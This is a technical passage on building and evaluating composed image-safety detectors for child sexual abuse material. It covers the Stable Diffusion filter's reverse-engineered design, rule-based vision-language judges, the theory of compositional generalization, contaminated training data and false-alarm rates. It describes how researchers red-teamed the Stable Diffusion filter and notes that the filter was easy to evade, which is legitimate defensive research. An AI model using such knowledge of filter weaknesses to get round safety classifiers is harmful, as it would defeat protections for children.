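The safety filter in Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator that Stability AI released in 2022, is an early public example of one concept lowering another's threshold. Rando, Paleka and colleagues worked out the filter's design from its code in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022). The filter uses CLIP to turn each generated image into a vector of 768 numbers, then compares it with 17 stored vectors. Each stored vector represents a sexual concept, written as a short caption such as "nude" or "explicit content", and has its own similarity threshold between 0.18 and 0.22. If the image's similarity to any stored vector exceeds that vector's threshold, the filter blacks out the image.

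Three more vectors represent young children. When an image is close enough to any of them, the filter lowers all 17 thresholds by 0.01, so the threshold for "nude" falls from 0.19 to 0.18. This change is substantial because all 17 thresholds lie within a range of 0.04. The child-related vectors can't block an image by themselves, so an ordinary photograph of a child passes unless it is also close enough to a sexual concept. Rando and colleagues called this two-level approach sensible but its implementation simplistic.

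The filter also blocked harmless pictures. When the researchers asked the generator for photographs of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked 8 of 15. It blocked none when they replaced the name with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP had placed pictures of Trump close to the caption "nsfw", for no reason visible in the pictures.

Fifteen images are too few to estimate an error rate, but the test reveals a weakness in the design. The filter joins its 17 concepts with OR, so one odd association is enough to block an image. A conjunction would be less prone to this kind of error, since both parts would have to respond wrongly to an image with neither concept. It could still make the error, though, because Rando and colleagues also describe abstract images that came close to both a child-related concept and a sexual one.

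Lowering the thresholds only helps with content that the main concepts cover. None of the 17 concerned violence, so violent images of children passed. (The filter was also easy to evade, which is a question of robustness.)

Users could not easily discover any of this, because the developers published the vectors without the captions. The developers told the researchers that they did so to limit users' exposure to explicit content. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 captions exactly by running lists of words through CLIP and looking for vectors identical to the published ones. An assessor should not have to do this, and can reasonably ask a developer for the concepts, thresholds and combining rule.

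### Turning a rule into questions

In January 2025, researchers at Meta, Rutgers University and elsewhere published a more elaborate method. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling*, describe CLUE, which applies a written set of rules to images without any labelled examples. ("MLLM" stands for multimodal large language model, a category that includes vision-language models.)

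CLUE begins by making the rules more objective. A language model rates each rule from 1 to 10 for objectivity, then revises it until it scores at least 9. One rule about people in swimwear or underwear banned poses with the legs apart "in a suggestive way". The revised version replaced that phrase with an angle of more than 90 degrees. Accuracy rose from 74% to 98% on 50 images generated to break the rule and 50 that came close to breaking it.

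The improvement shows that a vision-language model can apply a measurable rule more reliably, but not that the measurable rule covers the same images as the vague one. An image of a swimmer stretching before a race could break the new rule, while a suggestive pose could comply with it. Another revised rule bans any image of two people lying on a bed and touching, which would include a parent reading a child a bedtime story. US law depends partly on whether an image is suggestive, so a builder who rewrites the definition this way should ask a lawyer what the new wording leaves out and adds.

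Next, in relevance screening, CLUE uses CLIP to compare the image with each rule and drops the rules that seem unrelated to it. At the default setting, this removed 67% of the rules and kept 96.6% of those that the images broke. Screening saves time, but the later steps can't recover a rule that it wrongly drops.

A language model has already split each remaining rule into a chain of preconditions, simpler conditions that must all hold for an image to break the rule. For a rule banning images of people or animals with visible, bloody injuries that seem likely to kill them, CLUE checks whether a person or animal is visible, whether the body has visible, bloody injuries, and whether the injuries seem likely to cause death. GPT-4o misjudged an image when Wang and colleagues gave it a whole rule, but judged a single precondition correctly in all ten attempts. Each added precondition is another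 chance to miss a violation, but in CLUE the easier questions more than made up for this. Removing the chains reduced accuracy from 87.4% to 82.7% with one model and from 86.2% to 82.2% with another.

CLUE then asks a vision-language model a yes-or-no question about each precondition. It computes a score by dividing the probability that the model's next word is "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", rather than relying on the written answer. The natural threshold is 0.5, but the scores are biased. If a condition is very rare in the training data, the score can stay below 0.5 even for images that meet it. Other parts of the image can also distort the score. For example, a bare upper body can raise the score for a question about whether the lower body is unclothed, because the two often appear together in training images.

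To correct for the wording of the question, CLUE scores the question again without the image. If the score without the image is m, CLUE rejects the condition when the score with the image is below 0.7m and accepts it when that score is above 0.8 + 0.2m. For m = 0.2, these limits are 0.14 and 0.84. To correct for the surroundings, CLUE uses an object detector to find the region the question is about, removes that region from the image and scores the question again. If the score falls by more than 0.6, CLUE accepts the condition, because the evidence was in that region.

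This correction step raised the accuracy of InternVL2-8B, a small vision-language model, from 66.6% to 87.4%. Leaving out only the test with the missing region lowered recall from 91.2% to 90.5%, so most of the gain probably comes from the comparison with the question asked without the image.

When a score is inconclusive, CLUE has the model reason about the condition step by step and then summarise its answer. This is slower but more reliable for doubtful images, and it gives a reviewer an explanation to check. InternVL2-8B used this step slightly more than once per image on average.

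### How well CLUE worked

Wang and colleagues built a test from 14 rules about nudity, sexual poses and injuries. For each rule, they used an image generator to make 40 to 60 images that broke it and the same number that came close to breaking it but didn't. This produced about 700 unsafe and 700 borderline-safe images. They compared CLUE with the simpler method of giving a model all the rules in one question. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from the published recall and accuracy, assuming equal numbers of safe and unsafe images.

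| Model | One question: recall | One question: false positive rate | One question: accuracy | CLUE: recall | CLUE: false positive rate | CLUE: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 36.7% | 1% | 68.0% | 88.9% | 16% | 86.3% |
| InternVL2-8B | 32.3% | 1% | 65.9% | 91.2% | 16% | 87.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 80.0% | 47% | 66.6% | 93.6% | 21% | 86.2% |
| InternVL2-76B | 79.7% | 9% | 85.5% | 95.9% | 6% | 94.8% |

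The largest model gave the best accuracy, 94.8%, and with it CLUE improved both recall and the false positive rate. With the two smallest models, CLUE found more than twice as many unsafe images but wrongly flagged 16% of the safe ones instead of about 1%. An operator with few reviewers might not want that tradeoff, especially if unsafe images are rare on its service.

Every safe image in the test was a near miss, which made the test harder. But the researchers generated the images from prompts based on the rules and discarded those that didn't match their prompts well, which probably made the test easier by removing many ambiguous cases. None of the 14 rules mentions age, so the results are evidence about conjunctions in general, not about CSAM.

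CLUE is also slow. It took 22 seconds per image with InternVL2-8B on one high-end graphics processor, and 102 seconds with InternVL2-76B on four. Freepik's classifier takes 16 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues suggest using CLUE to label images and then training a smaller, faster model on the labels. A company can't do this for CSAM, because the smaller model would still need forbidden images to learn from. CLUE could still serve as a second check on the few images that a fast detector flags.

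### Newer models and longer rules

The closest thing to a replication with 2026 models is *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* by Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), though it uses different rules and images. They built their own version of CLUE and tested it on images that break US food hygiene rules, New York building rules, Meta's content rules or the UK advertising code, along with safe images that closely resemble them. The table gives their F1 scores with Google's Gemma 4 26B. F1 combines precision and recall into one figure and is 100 when both are perfect.

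| Method | Food hygiene | Construction | Platform content | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in one prompt | 45.4 | 78.6 | 26.6 | 57.1 |
| CLUE | 71.7 | 72.1 | 57.9 | 44.2 |
| GUARDEN | 84.4 | 86.4 | 69.0 | 74.9 |

These scores are much lower than CLUE's best F1 in the original test, which was 94.9. On construction and advertising, CLUE did worse than simply putting the rules in the prompt. Changing the model didn't solve the problem. CLUE scored between 64 and 69 with Qwen 3.5 27B, and between 39 and 71 with GPT-5.4-mini.

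The two tests aren't directly comparable. Kim and colleagues counted a result as correct only if the method named the right rule, whereas the original test checked only whether it correctly classified an image as safe or unsafe. They were also promoting their own system, GUARDEN. Even so, the pattern of errors suggests that long rules are a real weakness of CLUE. Its F1 was 78.5 on the simplest third of the advertising rules and 27.1 on the most complex third. On another research group's simpler list of unsafe categories, CLUE scored 70.8 and GUARDEN 71.1.

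GUARDEN turns each rule into a small program that joins conditions with AND, OR and NOT. It can also require several conditions to hold for the same object. For a rule about blocked exits, it looks for an object that is an obstruction, lies inside the corridor and is not a permitted fixture. A CSAM detector needs the same kind of link, because the person who looks under 18 must also be the one involved in the explicit conduct. When Kim and colleagues removed GUARDEN's checks on how objects relate, its average F1 fell by 30%.

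Splitting the rules also reduced false alarms on images that show a child. When Gemma 4 received a whole rule for such an image, it reported a violation in 9.7% of the cases where the rule didn't apply. GUARDEN reduced this to 0.8%. A model that reads the whole rule at once may let the presence of a child affect its judgement of the other conditions, and asking about each condition separately makes this less likely.

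A person should probably write, or at least check, the logic that combines the concepts. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RuleSafe-VL*, broke platform policies into 93 simple rules and asked ten models how the rules were related. A rule might apply only if another was satisfied, or it might override another or shift its threshold. The best model's F1, averaged over the types of relation, was only 64.8. The models were little better at recognising when an image and its text gave too little information for a decision. A composed detector therefore needs to be able to send uncertain images to a reviewer, as well as flag or pass them.

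In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) labelled images for their research in two separate steps. First, three vision-language models described each image's attributes, such as whether it showed exposed nudity or a medical setting, and a majority vote settled disagreements. Ordinary code then applied the policy to those attributes. The three models agreed on 97.5% of the attributes, although models can agree and still be wrong. Because the steps are separate, an assessor can trace a wrong decision to either a wrong attribute or a faulty line in the policy.

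Mistakes in the logic can be serious but easy to fix. One of GUARDEN's advertising rules scored an F1 of 1.3 because its program was missing a condition. After Kim and colleagues added it, the score rose to 100.

### What the comparison with trained classifiers measures

Wang and colleagues also ran several trained classifiers on their 1,400 images, including the Stable Diffusion filter and LLaVA Guard, a vision-language model trained on labelled unsafe images. These classifiers were between 59.9% and 62.5% accurate and found at most 41.6% of the unsafe images. CLUE was 86.2% accurate with LLaVA-v1.6-34B, which is also the base model for LLaVA Guard.

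The comparison doesn't show that written rules work better than training on examples, because the trained classifiers had learned other definitions of "unsafe". In this test, a picture of a person in a bath is unsafe because one of the 14 rules bans it. A classifier that passes the picture may be applying its own rules perfectly. CLUE received the test's rules, which most of the classifiers had no way to take as input. Wang and colleagues say the purpose of the comparison was to show how poorly such classifiers carry over to new rules.

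Other results support that narrower conclusion. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared QwenGuard-7B, a classifier from the LLaVA Guard project, with the model it was trained from. Training raised F1 from 57.1 to 84.6 on the project's own test. On two tests with other rules, it raised F1 only from 41.7 to 43.6 on one and lowered it from 48.7 to 32.8 on the other.

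The training method also matters. Piao and colleagues used the same images to train another model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct decisions under a stated policy. It scored 71.8, 62.4 and 45.6, which was somewhat worse than the previous model on the familiar rules but much better on one of the other tests.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared rules and examples more fairly. It tested models on posts from the social network Bluesky, with either the written policy or examples of past decisions in the prompt. On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 60 with the policy and 59 with the examples. Only about 27 of those posts were unsafe, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. The model also wasn't trained on the examples, and including them in the prompt roughly tripled the time and cost.

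Kim and colleagues made the fairest comparison by training Gemma 4 on labelled images for the same rules that GUARDEN applied. The trained model scored 81.2 on food hygiene and 89.1 on construction, while GUARDEN scored 88.7 and 91.1. The trained model also scored well above CLUE, which got about 72 on each, although it was tested on a smaller set of images. Most of the gap between the two methods disappeared once both used the same rules. But the researchers could generate as many training images of dirty kitchens and blocked corridors as they needed, and someone building a CSAM detector cannot lawfully do the same.

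## Whether recognition carries over to an unseen combination

The classifier can find the forbidden class only if its age part and its conduct part both work on a kind of image that neither saw in training. Either part could easily fail. The age part may have learned to rely on school uniforms and playgrounds as well as faces, and the conduct part may respond less to people who don't look like the adults in its training images.

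The most direct evidence so far comes from the test on the Polish hotline's images. A classifier trained only on lawful images did much worse than one trained on the hotline's own images. The two sets of training images differed in more than people's ages, so the test can't show how much of the gap was due to age. Most of the other evidence comes from mathematics and experiments with harmless concepts, such as colour and shape.

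### Four points on a grid

An encoder is the part of a vision model that turns an image into a vector. Real encoders produce hundreds of numbers, but suppose one produces only two. The first is high when the image shows a child, and the second when the image is explicit. Each part of the detector reads one number and responds if it is above 0.5.

| Cell | If the effects add up | If the concepts interact |
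|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of an adult | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Ordinary photograph of a child | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Explicit image of an adult | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Forbidden class | (1, 1) | (0.3, 1) |

In the middle column, the difference between an adult and a child is always (1, 0), and the difference between an ordinary image and an explicit one is always (0, 1). Adding both differences to the starting point gives (1, 1), so both parts respond. Vectors that combine this way have an additive, or linear, structure.

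In the right-hand column, the two concepts together also produce an interaction of (-0.7, 0). The conduct part still works, but the age part reads 0.3, so the detector misses the image. The first three rows are the same in both columns, so a builder can't tell which column is correct by testing those cells. Lowering the age threshold to 0.25 would fix this case, but the builder can't know that 0.25 is low enough.

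Some interactions are harmless. For example, if the forbidden class were at (0.6, 1), the vectors wouldn't add up exactly, but both parts would still respond.

A related failure can be detected in the open cells. Suppose the encoder treats explicitness as a sign of adulthood, so that explicit images of adults are at (-0.7, 1). Even if the effects add up perfectly, the forbidden class would still be at (0.3, 1), because (1, 0) plus (-0.7, 1) is (0.3, 1). But this time the age part also gives adults a lower score in explicit images than in ordinary ones, which a builder can and should check for with lawful images. A large difference is a warning, although finding no difference doesn't rule out an interaction.

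The idea that CLIP's vectors are partly additive is a few years old. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager et al., 2023) estimates a vector for each concept by averaging the vectors of all the combinations that include it, then adds these "ideal words" together to approximate the vectors of whole phrases. *Learning to Compose Soft Prompts for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (Nayak, Yu and Bach, 2023) instead replaces the words for attributes and objects in CLIP's captions with learned vectors, trains these on known pairs, and recombines them to describe new pairs. Both methods can produce a caption vector for a combination that no one has photographed, but they can't guarantee that images of the combination will be close to it.

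### What perfect generalization requires

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, worked out what an encoder's vectors must look like if recognition is to carry over reliably. They assume that the encoder is fixed and that a developer trains a simple classifier, called a readout, for each concept. The readout multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. They set three requirements:

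- **Divisibility:** the readouts must be able to express every combination of concepts, so that some vector would receive each possible set of answers.
- **Transferability:** after training on any permitted set of combinations, the readouts must classify all combinations correctly, including the unseen ones.
- **Stability:** training on a different permitted set must not change the probability that a readout gives for any image.

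Transferability already implies divisibility. The paper lists divisibility separately because it requires a vector to have at least as many numbers as there are concepts. Even small CLIP models use 512 numbers per vector, which is more than enough for two concepts.

The smallest training set in the proof contains an anchor combination and, for each concept, one combination that differs from the anchor only in that concept. With two concepts, this makes three combinations. If the anchor is an ordinary photograph of an adult, the other two are an ordinary photograph of a child and an explicit image of an adult. These are the only three combinations that a builder can study.

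The proof is easiest to follow with two concepts. A builder could leave out any one of the four cells, so there are four possible training sets. In each, one age group has only one example. For instance, the three open cells include one with a child and two with adults.

The usual training method, gradient descent with cross-entropy loss, tends towards the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the two groups. A lone example lies on the edge of this margin, where its score is +1 for a child or -1 for an adult. Each of the four cells is the lone example in one of the four training sets. Stability requires the same age readout from every set, so all four cells must score exactly +1 or -1 for age. Explicitness therefore can't affect the age score.

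The widest margin also lies along the shortest line from the lone example to the other group. That line might end at one of the two cells in the other group or somewhere between them. Uselis and colleagues compare two training sets that must give the same readout, and show that ending between the cells would shift the explicitness score in opposite directions in the two sets. The shift must therefore be zero, and the line must end at the cell that differs only in age. This makes the step from adult to child the same for ordinary and explicit images, so the four cells form a parallelogram. Since explicitness doesn't affect the age score, the step from ordinary to explicit is at right angles (orthogonal) to the step from adult to child, and the parallelogram is a rectangle.

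The encoder that treated explicitness as a sign of adulthood fails this last condition. Its four points form a parallelogram, but not a rectangle.

### Why the proof can't certify a detector

The main theorem is that if a model generalizes perfectly in the sense defined above, its vectors must be linear and orthogonal. The paper also proves the converse under the same idealized assumptions, so readouts trained on any three corners of a rectangle will classify the fourth correctly. But a builder can rely on the converse only if they know that the forbidden class is at the fourth corner. The open cells can't show this, because any three points can be completed to make a parallelogram, so they fit an additive structure perfectly wherever the fourth cell really is.

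The builder needs only images from the open cells to check half of the condition, which is that the age step and the explicitness step are at right angles at the anchor.

The theorem also requires more than a CSAM detector needs. Stability compares four training sets, three of which contain the forbidden class. A builder will train only on the fourth, and the resulting detector has to give the right answers, but not the same probabilities as training on the other three would give. A detector for which the forbidden class is at (0.6, 1) violates the theorem's condition but still works, so an encoder that isn't perfectly linear may be good enough.

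The proof also differs from practice in other ways. It represents each combination by a single point, but real images in a cell are spread out, and some will be close to the boundary. Its list of concepts records which attributes are present in an image, but not which person has them. It also assumes that the age readout was trained on explicit images of adults, whereas many age estimators were trained only on ordinary photographs. Leaving out the explicit images makes no difference if the cells form a rectangle, because the two ordinary cells give the same age boundary. If the cells don't form a rectangle, explicit images of adults can help reveal the problem.

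### How close current encoders come

Uselis and colleagues measured more than two dozen encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. SigLIP resembles CLIP but uses a different training loss, and DINO learns from images without captions. The researchers used images of computer-generated animals, simple coloured shapes, and photographs of objects in controlled positions. These collections include every combination of the chosen concepts, so the researchers could test how well the vectors add up.

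The main measure was R², the share of the variation in the encoder's vectors that can be explained by adding one vector per concept value. A perfectly additive encoder would score 1. The trained encoders scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and the random baseline between 0.12 and 0.42. A high R² doesn't guarantee that the vectors encode every concept. In a made-up example, vectors that carried no information about one of the two concepts had an R² of 0.991, because the other concept accounted for nearly all the variation. Rescaling the data so that every direction counted equally lowered the score to 0.564. Anyone who reports a high R² for an encoder should say whether they rescaled the data this way.

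The encoders' directions for different concepts were closer to orthogonal than those of an untrained network. Their average cosine similarity, which is 0 for directions at right angles, was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 for the untrained network.

The researchers then trained readouts on 10% of the combinations and tested them on unseen combinations. Encoders with a higher R² tended to do better. The relationship held when the share of combinations used for training changed, although it flattened on the easier collections, where almost every encoder did well.

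This is a reasonable basis for choosing between encoders, but it isn't evidence that any of them can support a CSAM detector. None of the collections involved age or explicitness, and an encoder may be additive for some concepts but not others. Calculating a meaningful R² for age and explicitness would require images from all four cells.

### Variety matters more than quantity

Collecting more lawful images might improve a poor detector. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tested this in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* They trained networks from scratch to recognise two concepts at once, such as a digit and its colour. Each concept had n possible values, and each network saw each value in only k combinations. The test used the remaining combinations.

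With n = 3 and k = 2, the networks saw six of the nine combinations and were almost perfect on new images of those six. On the other three, digit recognition accuracy fell by about 78%. Accuracy rarely fell equally for both concepts. In every collection, it fell by no more than 17% for at least one concept, but by much more for others. This matches the (0.3, 1) example, where one part fails and the other works normally.

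Adding images of the same combinations didn't solve the problem. The researchers quadrupled the training data, to as many as 120,000 images, and accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones. However, this experiment used k = 1, so each shape, for example, appeared in only one colour. Training on such data can't teach a network whether to use shape or colour, however many images there are. The open cells are less confusing, because adults appear in both ordinary and explicit images, and ordinary images show both adults and children.

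Training on more varied combinations did help. When the networks were trained on over 75% of the combinations, their vectors became strongly additive, with an R² above 0.8, and accuracy on the unseen combinations was above 90% for most of the collections. Accuracy was 60% to 80% when they were trained on between 25% and 75% of the combinations.

The networks in that middle range had learned the information they needed. When the researchers trained new readouts on examples of every combination, accuracy reached 100%. The readouts trained only on the familiar combinations had used that information wrongly. The same could happen with CSAM. An encoder's vectors might contain enough information for a classifier trained on examples to work well, while a composed detector that uses the same encoder fails.

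Three of the four cells are open, but this 75% coverage shouldn't reassure a builder, because the percentages in the study come from larger grids in which the gaps were spread out and every value appeared in the same number of training combinations. If a builder divides age into years and conduct into degrees of explicitness, the missing combinations form a solid block, with every age under 18 missing from every explicit category. The study didn't test a gap of this shape, and generalizing to one is probably harder.

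Still, the results suggest that a builder should put more effort into varying the training examples than into collecting more of them. For the age part, this could mean photographs of children and adults in the same clothes, places and lighting, so that age is the only consistent difference between them. For the conduct part, it could mean photographs of adults of many ages and body types.

Uselis and colleagues also tested encoders pretrained on large datasets, including CLIP and DINOv2. All of them did better than the networks trained from scratch, but they too improved when the readouts were trained on more combinations. CLIP was best at colour, while DINOv2 was best at shape and orientation. A single encoder may therefore not suit both parts of a detector.

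The same paper includes a proof that if an encoder's vectors are perfectly additive and the vectors for different values are sufficiently independent, seeing each value in two combinations is enough to recognise the other combinations. But a detector with two yes-or-no concepts has only four combinations, and seeing each value in two of them means seeing all four, so only the 2026 proof is useful for such a detector.

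### Training CLIP with a deliberate gap

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) asked whether a CLIP model that has seen photographs of cats and dogs, but sketches only of cats, can recognise a sketch of a dog. As with the open cells, three combinations are familiar and one is missing. They trained their own CLIP models, mainly on captioned photographs, and controlled which objects appeared in other styles, such as sketches, clip art and paintings.

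The table shows how often the models recognised sketches of objects they had seen only in other styles. The exception is the model in the last row, which had also trained on sketches of the tested objects.

| Training images | Accuracy on the tested sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5% |
| Photographs, and sketches of other objects | 19.2% |
| Photographs and several other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
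| Photographs, several other styles, and sketches of other objects | 28.1% |
| The same, but with sketches only of objects that were not possible answers in the test | 36.9% |
| Photographs, several other styles, and sketches that include the tested objects | 44.3% |

A wider range of styles clearly helped. But even with several styles and some sketches, the model reached only 28.1%, compared with 44.3% for the model trained on sketches of the tested objects. The gap was smaller with clip art, 27.6% against 36.6%.

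Models trained on sketches of other objects did slightly worse than models trained on no sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the models had learned a shortcut. If every training sketch shows an object from a certain group, a model may learn to classify any new sketch as an object from that group. To test this, the researchers trained models on sketches of objects that weren't among the answer choices in the test. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%, which supports their explanation.

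A CSAM detector could take a similar shortcut and treat explicitness as a sign of adulthood. The remedy that worked for sketches isn't available because the age classifier only distinguishes adults from minors, so there is no third group to use instead. It may be safer to train the age classifier without explicit images and reserve explicit images of adults for testing it.

The results were much worse for Quickdraw, a collection of very rough drawings. One model recognised 50.7% of the drawings when it had seen the object drawn in this style before, but only 1.7% when it had not. A detector could therefore do well in all three open cells and still fail almost completely in the fourth.

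Kempf and colleagues first thought that captions naming the drawing style might be causing the low accuracy. When they removed the style names, the vectors for the rough drawings moved closer to those for other images of the same objects, but accuracy on the unseen objects fell further, to 0.7%. The network's earlier layers were still processing the drawings differently from other images. This is a reason for caution about any check that uses only an encoder's final vectors, including the right-angle check.

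These were small models, trained on about half a million to ten million images, and larger ones might generalize better. Choosing among many objects is also a different task from answering two yes-or-no questions, so the percentages can't be converted into an expected recall for a CSAM detector. But the researchers found similar results with other photograph collections, other types of image encoder and SigLIP's training loss, so the weakness doesn't seem to come from one choice of model.

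### Whether "zero-shot" models have seen the forbidden class

In these experiments, the researchers chose which combinations the models were trained on. A builder who downloads an encoder usually can't be sure what was in its training data. Even if the builder uses the encoder zero-shot, the billions of web images it was trained on may have included the forbidden class.

LAION-5B is an open collection of more than five billion links to captioned web images, and developers used parts of it to train the Stable Diffusion image generators. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched it using exact and perceptual hashes, classifiers and comparisons between similar images. The search found many hundreds of known child sexual abuse images, as well as new ones that outside organisations later verified. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering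 AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected images, of which outside experts had confirmed 1,008. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers didn't view any abuse content. They reported the matches to NCMEC, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible.

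LAION, the non-profit behind the collection, withdrew it and compared it with 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, as well as Thiel's own list. LAION (2024) reported 2,236 matching links, or about one in 2.6 million, including the 1,008 that Stanford had confirmed. LAION describes the figure as an upper limit, because many of the links were probably dead by then, and says it refutes claims that there were many thousands.

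The collection could have contained more than 2,236 abuse images, though no one knows how many more. LAION's exact hashes would have missed altered copies and any image not yet on a list. A link that was dead in 2024 may also have worked when a developer downloaded the images to train a model two years earlier.

Some widely used encoders were trained on these links. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, includes models trained on the English part of LAION-5B, where LAION found 788 matches with Thiel's list alone. Uselis and colleagues included one of these models among the encoders they measured in 2026. OpenAI hasn't published the original CLIP's training data, so outsiders can't check it the same way. Fortune (2023) pointed out that Stanford had scanned only LAION's collection and that other public collections might contain such images too.

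A few thousand images among billions may have little effect on what an encoder learns. Thiel similarly wrote, in a report quoted by 404 Media, that the images might not greatly change an image generator's output, since the generator could already combine the concepts of children and sexual activity, but that they probably had some influence. Thiel was particularly concerned about repeated copies of the same image, which can reinforce a model's memory of specific victims. No one seems to have measured the effect on a detector.

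Even a small effect would make test results harder to interpret. If a detector built on such an encoder performs well on real CSAM, its success might come from compositional generalization or from images that the encoder saw in training.

LAION's investigation also produced rare evidence about how an explicitness score behaves on the forbidden class. The collection includes a score from 0 to 1 for how likely each image is to be unsafe. Most of the abuse images that Thiel found scored above 0.95, and LAION lists 92 that scored lower. This is encouraging evidence that a general explicitness detector can recognise the conduct part of most abuse images, but Thiel used classifiers as part of the search, so images with high scores may have been more likely to be found. The scores don't measure whether a classifier can recognise the age part.

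A builder who wants a cleaner encoder can look for one trained on Re-LAION-5B, the revised collection, which excludes every link to abuse images that the partner organisations could identify by July 2024. A stricter version also leaves out about 176 million links to remove most explicit images of any kind. This version is less likely to contain abuse images that no one has identified yet, but an encoder trained on it will have seen few explicit images of adults. The conduct part would then have to learn almost everything about explicitness from the builder's own collection.

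## False alarms when both parts are present

A detector has to catch forbidden images and also pass permitted ones, which are far more numerous. Requiring two concepts prevents false alarms on most images that contain neither, but many permitted images contain one concept, and some contain both.

### Why detectors flag permitted images

One cause is an error in one of the parts. The age part may estimate the age of an adult in a pornographic photograph as 16, or the conduct part may wrongly detect sexual conduct in a photograph of a family at the beach. Age estimators are least reliable near 18, and people just over 18 are probably more common in pornography than in ordinary photographs.

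In other images, both concepts are present but belong to different people, as in the screenshot with a family photograph and an adult advertisement. A school group standing in front of a nude painting could cause the same error if the conduct part responds to paintings.

Both concepts can also apply to the same person in a legal image, such as a parent's photograph of a baby in the bath or a picture taken for a doctor. In these cases the classifier detects each concept correctly, but the rule that combines them is too broad.

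Whether a false alarm comes from a faulty part or a faulty rule depends on how the builder defined each concept. If the conduct part is meant to detect sexually explicit conduct, it makes an error when it flags a medical photograph. If it is meant to detect exposed private parts, as many free nudity detectors do, its output is correct and the rule is at fault. An assessor therefore needs the written definition of each concept before deciding whether to replace a part or change the rule.

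In August 2022, the New York Times reported that Google had wrongly accused two fathers of child abuse over medical photographs, according to the digital-rights group EFF. The men, one in San Francisco and one in Houston, had each photographed his small child's genital infection because medical professionals asked for pictures. Google's software flagged the photographs in February 2021, its human reviewers failed to correct the error, and the company reported both men. Local police investigated and quickly cleared them. Google refused to restore the San Francisco father's account even after he sent a police document stating that there had been no crime.

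Companies publish little about how their scanning works, so outsiders can't tell whether Google's classifier combined separate concepts. But a detector that looked for both a child and nudity would probably have flagged the same photographs, and it would have been applying its rule correctly. Looking more closely at the pictures wouldn't have helped the reviewers, because the pictures didn't show that medical professionals had requested them.

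EFF also cites a Facebook study of 150 accounts reported for alleged CSAM, which found that 75% had shared images for "non-malicious" reasons such as outrage or poor humour. That finding concerns the users' motives and doesn't show that the images were innocent, so it provides little evidence of how often detectors make mistakes.

Whether an image is permitted can also depend on the country. Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA (2025), received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and found that 106,353, or 52%, were relevant under German criminal law. This shows how much can depend on a legal judgement made after detection. The 52% figure isn't an error rate for classifiers, because the reports came from many kinds of detection and some concerned offences other than sharing images.

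### Ten million images

An invented example shows how these errors combine. Suppose a service examines 10,000,000 images, of which 100 belong to the forbidden class. The age part has a recall of 0.94 and a false positive rate of 0.05. The conduct part has a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.01. Their errors are independent, and the detector flags an image when both parts respond.

| Group | Images | Chance of a flag | Flags |
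|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden class | 100 | 0.94 × 0.95 = 89.3% | 89 |
| Innocent, with both concepts | 8,000 | 0.94 × 0.95 = 89.3% | 7,144 |
| Child only | 1,500,000 | 0.94 × 0.01 = 0.94% | 14,100 |
| Explicit adult content only | 400,000 | 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75% | 19,000 |
| Neither | 8,091,900 | 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05% | 4,046 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | | 44,379 |

The detector finds 89% of forbidden images and wrongly flags only 0.44% of permitted ones. Yet its precision is 0.2%, so a reviewer would have to examine about 500 flagged images to find one forbidden image.

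Misreadings cause 84% of the flags in this example. The largest group of these is explicit images of adults, even though the age part wrongly responds to only 5% of them. The true rate may be higher if the builder measured it on adults of all ages. If it is 15%, this group produces 57,000 flags instead of 19,000, and precision falls to 0.11%.

False alarms can be more common in group photographs. If an age part has a 5% chance of mistaking each adult for someone under 18, and reports a child whenever anyone seems to be under 18, it has about a 19% chance of reporting a child in a picture of four adults. A false positive rate measured on single faces therefore understates the rate for images with several people.

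Independent errors are also a favourable assumption here, because false alarms increase when both parts respond wrongly to the same permitted images, even though overlapping misses raise joint recall. In the worst case, the age part would misread every image with neither concept that the conduct part misreads. Images with neither concept would then produce about 81,000 flags instead of 4,046.

Suppose instead that both parts were perfect. The detector would flag the 100 forbidden images and the 8,000 innocent images that contain both concepts, so its precision would be 1.2%. Further work on the parts couldn't raise it, because the rule covers 80 innocent images for every forbidden one. The precision depends heavily on the figure of 8,000, which a builder would have to estimate for the particular service. With only 800 such images, the precision would be 11%.

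The base rate in the example may be too high. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items in 2024 and identified more than 26,000 as CSAM, or about 27 in every ten million. With 27 forbidden images instead of 100, the imperfect detector's precision would be about 0.05%. But Microsoft's figure covers only the material it found, and that may be mainly known images, since the report describes other companies as using classifiers to detect new material.

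### The error rates that services publish

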